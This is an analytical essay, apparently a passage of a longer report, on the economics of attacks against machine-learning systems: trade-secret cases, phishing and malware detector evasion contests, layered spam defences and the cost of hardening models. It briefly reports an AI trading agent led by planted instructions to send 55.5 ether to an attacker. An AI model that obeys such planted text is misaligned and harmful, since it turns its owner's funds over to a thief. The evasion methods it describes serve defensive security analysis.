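An employee can also exploit a firm's strategies without leaving. Two Sigma is a New York investment firm that uses statistical models to decide what to buy and sell for its clients. The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that Jian Wu, who built such models, secretly changed at least 14 of them between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the agency, the changed models effectively repeated the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, but Wu presented them as original.

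A copied forecast is worth much less to a firm than a new one and can be dangerous. Suppose a firm invests $10 million on the advice of each of two models. If one secretly copies the other, the firm holds $20 million of a single share instead of $10 million of each of two, and loses twice as much when the forecast is wrong. The SEC says the altered models caused at least $165 million of harm to some clients, which Two Sigma repaid.

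According to *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), Two Sigma had approved the models before Wu changed their settings. Prosecutors say Wu also tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and changed the settings again to hide the tampering after the firm discovered it. Two Sigma paid Wu about $23 million for one year and dismissed him in 2024. Prosecutors announced charges of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering in September 2025, when Wu was a fugitive. No court had ruled on these allegations.

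Two Sigma had already settled with the SEC, which announced in January 2025 that the firm would pay $90 million in penalties, partly for failing to deal with known weaknesses in its models (SEC, 2025). Employees had recognised the weaknesses by March 2019, more than two years before the first change attributed to Wu.

No rival learned anything from this. Wu could allegedly change the models directly, so he didn't need to fool them with designed inputs. If the allegations are true, he deceived the colleagues who approved the models and set his pay.

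### How firms protect themselves

If a program splits a large order by buying 100 shares at the start of every minute, other traders can easily spot the rhythm. Varying the size and timing of the trades at random removes it. But the program still buys more than it sells, and Korajczyk and Murphy found that high-frequency traders use that sort of imbalance.

A fund can partly hide the imbalance by placing bids and waiting for sellers, since each resulting trade looks as if a seller had started it. The four investors in the Swedish study did about 60% of their trading with waiting orders. They also seem to have noticed when others detected them, since their share of trading fell by about half after the high-frequency firms switched sides. Trading slowly is also risky, because other people may learn the same information in the meantime. On average, the price already reflected half of what the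 Swedish investors knew after three hours.

High-frequency traders also hide which trades are theirs. Until March 2014, the Swedish exchange published the names of the firms behind each trade at the end of the day. When it made this disclosure voluntary, many high-frequency traders stopped revealing their trades.

Firms rely on secrecy to guard against leaks by their own staff. Jane Street makes everyone sign confidentiality agreements, encrypts sensitive material and restricts who can see it. According to its complaint, Schadewald once suggested removing the strategy's profits from an internal financial record because they were large enough to attract attention. Jane Street had a legal reason to stress such precautions, since a trade secret is protected only if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. However, it doesn't usually ask employees to sign non-compete agreements,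 a risk that a more cautious firm might have avoided. It says the lawsuit was its first against a former employee in 24 years.

Strategies based on short-lived signals are harder to copy. If a pattern in the order book predicts prices for only a few minutes, a rival who needs most of a day to notice someone trading on it learns nothing useful. Copying is a greater danger for a strategy that stays profitable for months. Jane Street said that a competitor using its strategy could quickly reduce or eliminate the profits, which helps to explain why it went to court even though the case drew attention to those profits.

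These precautions suggest that firms take copying seriously and worry more about people who have seen the strategy than about strangers watching the market. Firms are less careful with their customers' information. ITG and Virtu both told the public they protected it while many of their employees could look at it.

### What outsiders can work out

Researchers have measured high-frequency traders joining large orders late, but can only infer that the traders do so because they have recognised the orders. The Swedish comparison and the Canadian rule change make that inference reasonable. Even if the inference is right, the traders learn only the direction of an order and perhaps that it will continue, not how the fund chose the share.

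Outsiders have also worked out a simple rule, as the Norwegian day traders did with Timber Hill's pricing program, but no published case shows an outsider reconstructing a complete modern strategy from its trades. Jane Street accused people who had helped to build its strategy, not outsiders. It argued that an outsider could not have identified or copied its trading because so much market information is hidden, though it had an interest in saying so as the plaintiff in a trade-secrets case.

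A rival would find it hard to work out a trading firm's strategy from its trades. Unlike someone who copies an AI model by querying it, a rival trader sees only anonymous trades mixed with everyone else's, and none of the data or reasoning behind them. Jane Street believed it could recognise its own strategy in a newcomer's orders, but it already knew the strategy.

Public records are a poor guide to how often outsiders succeed. A firm that worked out a competitor's method from market data would probably have broken no law, so no prosecution or lawsuit would reveal it, and the firm would earn more by keeping quiet.

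## Why most attackers use simpler methods

Sophisticated attacks on machine-learning systems are rare, by most explanations, because another method gives attackers a better return on their effort. Similarly, a trading firm that wants a rival's strategy will usually learn more by hiring someone who knows it than by studying anonymous trades.

### The attacker's inequality

For someone who wants money, an attack is worth making when

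sG − E − rF > B.

Here, s is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is the gain if it does, E is the cost of the effort, r is the chance of punishment, and F is the cost of that punishment. B is the net profit the attacker could make in the same time from the best alternative, which may be a different crime or a cruder version of the same one. A profitable attack is therefore still a poor choice if the alternative would earn more.

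Suppose a phishing page earns $500 if it gets past a detector. Blurring the logo takes $5 of the phisher's time and works 30% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.3 × $500 − $5 = $145 a page. A change computed to fool the detector would work 60% of the time and earn an average of $300 a page, but developing it would cost $5,000. The risk of arrest is the same for both. The computed change earns more than blurring only if the phisher can use it on at least 33 pages. If the detector's owner updates the detector after 20 pages and the change stops working, the phisher makes $1,000, compared with $2,900 from blurring.

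Herley (2014) argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that an attacker's costs include finding victims worth attacking and turning access into money. The attacker also has to average the gain over every attempt, including the failures. Herley points out that if online crime cost practically nothing, as many people assume, criminals would attack everyone constantly and spam would crowd out all other traffic.

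The inequality is harder to apply to protesters and artists, whose gains cannot be measured in money. It still helps explain their methods, since someone who can stop a driverless car with a traffic cone has little reason to study its vision model.

### Easier routes to the same goal

Many attacks in the research literature have a simpler substitute. Someone who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign could design special stickers, but Gilmer and colleagues note that knocking the sign over works against every model, from any angle and in any light. It also takes no expertise. They similarly argue that an intruder at a checkpoint with a human guard would do better with a realistic mask than with printed glasses that mislead face-recognition software, because the mask might fool the guard too.

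Raff and colleagues apply the argument to hospitals. Researchers have altered medical scans so that a model gives the wrong diagnosis, but anyone who can get into a hospital's computers and change a scan unnoticed could more easily change the patient's record. Hospitals may also use fraud-detection models in payroll and billing, but criminals mostly attack hospitals with ransomware, which locks their files until they pay. Raff and colleagues judge that this is because fooling the models would take more work and bring in less money.

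Instead of mounting adversarial attacks, malware authors can use packing tools, which scramble a program's contents until it runs. Criminals can get these tools without knowing anything about machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2020 contest in which the best detector, designed to withstand attackers who would probe it, stopped 77% of the altered malware that contestants submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector, mainly by embedding the malware inside another program.

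Other crimes don't involve fooling a model. The Next Web's *Fears of AI-powered hacking are misplaced* (2019), an opinion piece by someone who studied criminal markets, describes buyers of stolen passwords who use simple software to try them on one site after another. This works because people reuse passwords.

Better evidence comes from Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), who had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and tried both adversarial examples and much less sophisticated attacks. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they concluded that the less sophisticated attacks were more likely and just as hard to defend against.

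These comparisons explain the choice of method better than they explain a lack of attacks. Packing a program to get it past a machine-learning detector is still evasion, even though it requires no calculation. The comparisons also depend on what the attacker can reach. A dermatologist who wants an insurer's model to approve unnecessary surgery controls the photograph but not the insurer's records, so altering the record isn't an option. (Sending a photograph of somebody else's mole is, and it would be easier than calculating a change to the real one.)

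Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves its ordinary security but neglects its models, fooling the models will eventually become the easiest way to attack it. They therefore advise companies to plan for such attacks in the long term.

### Hidden and layered systems

Facebook's four layers of defence against spam show how little an attacker may gain by defeating one model. Suppose each layer lets through 30% of a spammer's posts, independently of the others. The share that gets through all four is

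0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.81%.

Suppose the spammer calculates changes that fool the image model in the last layer every time. The share of posts that get through rises to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%, so about 97% still fail.

The real layers aren't independent, which makes the spammer's job harder. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that if Facebook suspects an account but isn't sure enough to block it, it can lower the limit on how much the account may do. A professional spammer needs to post a lot, because few people who see an advertisement for fake sunglasses buy them, and that volume exposes the spammer. Someone who carefully imitated an ordinary user could escape notice, but would earn too little from so few posts. For this reason, Apruzzese and colleagues think Facebook's activity layer doesn't need to catch such people.

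Even attackers who know the software, the model and all its settings usually need trial and error. Evtimov and colleagues found that such attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, and they recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. They also found that physical adversarial examples are unstable on video. A pattern may nearly fool the model in one frame and have little effect in another, and the system's owner can treat this variation as a warning.

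Complexity can also create weak points. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, the flaws were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model let an invalid input through, the later models had to process data they weren't designed for, and their odd behaviour gave the attacker clues. Layered defences also didn't stop phishers from confusing a commercial detector with blurred logos.

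Secrecy protects a system only until attackers can find out how it works. Cylance's customers could take its antivirus program apart, and Google published the file-type model it used in Gmail. Secrecy also offers little protection against planted instructions, which require no knowledge of the model. It is therefore a good explanation for why gradient-based attacks are rare, but not for why attacks in general are rare.

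### Skill, time and the phishing contest

The best evidence on how much work an attack takes comes from a contest that ran from 6 August to 17 September 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the organisers' records. Each contestant received ten phishing pages and had to change the pages' code so that the pages looked the same on screen but got past seven machine-learning detectors. A page got past a detector if its phishing score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below 0.1. Contestants could see the scores, and the organisers broke ties in favour of those who had made fewer queries.

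Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries. The winners used just over half as many queries as the third-placed contestant, but they may have spent much more time. They were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky who finished on the last day, so they could have spent up to 84 person-days on the attack. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days. Nobody recorded the hours worked, so the real difference could be much smaller. The fourth-placed team seems to have automated its attack and probably spent little human effort on it.

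The cheapest method for a criminal would depend on the price of a query. If queries were free, the automated attack would probably be best. If each query used up a fake account worth $1, the automated attack would cost almost $10,000, and the third-placed contestant's method would cost $608 plus no more than 12 days' work. The winners said they had considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw how few queries the leader had used. They would have had less reason to drop it without the contest's scoring rule.

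The contest was easier than real phishing in one important way. Contestants got an exact score from each detector, which phishers normally can't see.

Even so, the contest is weak evidence that attacks require too much skill. One person got past seven detectors in less than two weeks, and an organised gang could easily spend that much time. A skilled person also needs to do the work only once if others can use the result. Artists use Nightshade without understanding gradients, and fraudsters buy tools that replace a phone's camera feed.

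Keeping such a tool working may cost more than building it. In a 2022 discussion on Twitter, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that calculating an adversarial example "is not the expensive part". He said the expensive part is the engineering needed to produce many varied attacks that share no telltale pattern. Berlin bet that if criminals used most published attacks at scale, Sophos would block the attacks within a few hours and the criminals would have to rewrite their tools. Nobody has tested this, and Sophos sells the protection. If he is right, the phisher who needs 33 pages to recover the cost of a calculated change may be blocked before reaching that number.

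### Attacks that have to pay at scale

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, asked why most internet users escape harm each year although nearly all of them neglect some precaution. An attacker who targets millions of people can't study each one, so an attack has to be profitable on average. If every user instead faced an attacker who tried everything, the weakest precaution would decide the outcome.

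Some people use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose finding one customer's dog's name takes ten minutes of work at $3 an hour. Finding a million names would cost $500,000. If those names opened 100 accounts and the attacker could get $500 from each, the attacker would take in $50,000 and lose $450,000 overall.

Herley separates attacks that take hardly more work as the number of victims grows, such as a mass phishing email, from attacks that need work on each victim. The second kind is profitable only if the attacker can pick out good targets in advance. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. Then any sign the attacker uses to choose victims must be about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. After decades of research on millions of cases, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common in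 women with breast cancer as in women without it.

Attackers who want money still have work to do after they get in. Herley notes that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs people who will accept the money and send it on by an irreversible method. The supply of such people limits these thefts more than the supply of passwords does. One network of hijacked computers sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

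There is far more data on software flaws than on adversarial attacks, so they offer a comparison. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks such flaws, counts 495 flaws for which the first evidence of use by attackers appeared in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the same period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that attackers have used about 6% of all published flaws. This share is larger partly because attackers have had years to use the older flaws.

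A known method of attack often doesn't lead to attacks. CIO Dive reports that in 2025 VulnCheck tracked exploits (code for attacking a flaw) for about 10,500 flaws, although much of the AI-generated code didn't work. VulnCheck's *state of exploitation 2026* (2026) counts 884 flaws that attackers were first seen using in 2025, about one for every 12 that had exploit code.

These figures make it unsurprising that criminals ignore most of the weaknesses researchers find in machine-learning models. The total harm could still be large, because attackers can use a single flaw against millions of computers. The figures include only the flaws that somebody noticed an attacker using.

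### The owner's side of the calculation

Attackers can keep using crude methods partly because owners often decide that hardening a model against attacks isn't worthwhile. Hardening, for example by training the model on attacks, usually makes it err more often on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues compare the harm from these errors with the harm from attacks.

Write A for the accuracy of the ordinary model, z for the accuracy that hardening sacrifices and p for the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that attacks fool the hardened model only as often as genuine inputs do. The average cost of a decision is

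cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

with the ordinary model, and

(1 − A + z) × (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

with the hardened one. Some of the paper's later equations contain slips, including a missing z and a minus sign in place of a plus, but these two starting costs are sound. Setting them equal and cancelling what they share gives

cₐpA = z(cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp),

so the break-even loss of accuracy is

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

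Hardening a model is worthwhile only if it reduces accuracy by less than the amount shown in the table, which assumes that an ordinary model is 95% accurate. The second attack rate in the table is the upper limit a company could estimate after auditing 10,000 decisions and finding no attacks.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack compared with an ordinary error | Largest loss of accuracy worth accepting |
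|---|---|---|
| 1% | The same | 0.95 percentage points |
| 1% | 100 times | 48 points |
| 0.03% | The same | 0.03 points |
| 0.03% | 100 times | 2.8 points |

Raff and colleagues start by assuming that a successful attack costs a company as much as an ordinary mistake, and they advise most companies against hardening their models. They acknowledge that the two costs can differ enormously. Someone who receives a loan by mistake may repay it, and a court can order them to, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. The table shows how much the advice depends on the ratio between the two costs. At a 1% rate of attack, a bank that loses 100 times as much to a fraudster as to an ordinary mistake should prefer a hardened model that is right less than half the time to an undefended one, if the hardened model does resist attack.

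Training is an extra expense, since hardening can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. If it adds D to the bill, the model makes N decisions and every error costs c, hardening pays when

Nc(pA − z) > D.

With attacks at 1%, a loss of half a percentage point and errors that cost $1 each, the company saves 0.45 cents per decision. It would need about 22 million decisions to recover $100,000.

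The calculation makes favorable assumptions about hardened models. Hardening the share-price networks cut the attacks' success rate only from over 90% to about 70%, and it lowered the networks' accuracy by about ten percentage points. With attacks at 1% of inputs, hardening would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did about 50 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

A more serious weakness is that the model holds p fixed, while real attackers respond to defences. An owner who leaves a system vulnerable may see few attacks for years, until criminals discover that it has become the easiest target. A successful defence can also look like a waste of money because it drives attackers away.

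Finally, the company that owns a model may not bear the cost of an attack on it. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a company that buys a malware detector and then has to pay a ransom because the detector missed the malware. The detector's maker may lose almost nothing if its contract limits its liability. Such a firm has less reason to harden its model than its customers would like.

Raff and colleagues recommend less expensive measures that make attacks harder without affecting the model's accuracy. A company can require a credit card before it lets anyone query a model, or retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. These measures most hinder attacks that take a long time to prepare, and have little effect on someone who can think of a new trick in ten minutes.

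### Where the explanations succeed and fail

If these explanations are right, attacks should be common where attempts take little money or effort, success directly gets attackers something they want, and punishment is unlikely. Much of the evidence fits. Spammers and phishers send huge numbers of messages at almost no cost per message. Job applicants can hide a list of skills in a resume in a few minutes and risk only one application. Adversarial hats are hard to design and unreliable, and nobody is known to have profited from one.

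Heavier punishment doesn't always prevent attacks. Spoofers risk prison, but JPMorgan's traders gained $172 million by spoofing over eight years. For most of that time, the chance of getting caught must have seemed small.

The clearest failure is model extraction, which Raff and colleagues rated as unrealistic before AI companies reported copying on a huge scale. The inequality still holds, because the gain from copying a language model turned out to be larger than they had assumed. But an explanation that is so easy to reconcile with a failed prediction is hard to test. Hardly anyone knows an attacker's costs, so one can always say afterwards that a rare attack wasn't worth mounting and a common one was.

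A fairer test is whether people calculate attacks when doing so is easy. Artists did so as soon as free programs did the work for them, which suggests that effort had been holding them back. Gmail's file-type model fits this explanation less well. Its weights were public and the reward for delivering malware is obvious, yet there is still no known criminal use of the method. Criminals may have had easier options, because the researchers had to begin with a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed, and a criminal with such a file could simply send it to people who don't use Gmail.

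Money is a minor consideration for some attackers. Raff and colleagues think governments should worry most, because hostile states can afford to try many methods at once. They also name banks, where the reward is high enough to justify more effort, and companies whose models many customers build into their own products, since one successful attack could reach all those customers. Even states have limited resources, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out, so they too have reason to try the easy methods first.

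### Agents with money and cheaper attacks

Attackers can gain more from planted instructions when an AI agent can make payments, mainly because the agent can transfer the money for them. A thief with a stolen bank password still has to get the money out in a way that the bank can't reverse. An agent that holds cryptocurrency can send it straight to the thief, as the trading agent AIXBT did with 55.5 ether. Owners can limit the gain by capping the agent's spending or approving payments themselves, but each approval makes the agent less convenient.

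AI also reduces the cost of the attacker's work. Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of a criminal's profit from a software flaw:

profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit.

An exploit for a program with few users probably costs less to develop, but the cost falls much less than the number of users does, so criminals concentrate on popular software. Suppose an exploit earns an average of $1 per user and costs $100,000 to develop for a program with 10 million users, but $20,000 for one with 10,000 users. The first makes a profit of $9.9 million and the second loses $10,000. If AI cut the second cost to $1,000, the small program would become worth attacking, as would thousands of others like it. The same should apply to models that only one company uses, which so far would have earned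 attackers too little to justify the work.

Attacks that need work on each victim could change even more. If software could search a person's public posts for the dog's name at two cents a time, searching for a million names would cost $20,000 instead of $500,000, and the 100 accounts, together worth $50,000, would yield a profit. Similarly, if an AI agent cut the phisher's cost of developing a calculated change from $5,000 to $100, that change would be a better choice than blurring the logo, even for the first page.

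However, AI also lowers the cost of the alternatives. An agent that could calculate a change to a phishing page could also write more convincing emails, try hundreds of ordinary blurs or look for flaws in a bank's website. In the inequality, B rises along with the profit from the sophisticated attack, and the attacker's choice depends only on the difference between them. Lower costs should therefore lead to more attacks, but not necessarily to a larger share of sophisticated ones.

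Early figures for software flaws show no surge in attacks from AI-assisted discovery. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%, almost the same share as for flaws overall. VulnCheck's *state of exploitation 1h 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws with AI. Only 126 had become entries in the public list of flaws, and attackers had used one. Defenders made many of these discoveries, so software owners may have fixed the flaws before criminals learned of them. The share of exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication also fell, from about 29% in 2025 to 23% in the first half of 2026. That share should have risen if AI had given criminals a large head start, though half a year is a short period to judge from.

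The same report lists AI products as a new target, including agents, tools for building models and the gateways companies use to connect to models. The attackers it counts got in through published software flaws, as they would with any other product.
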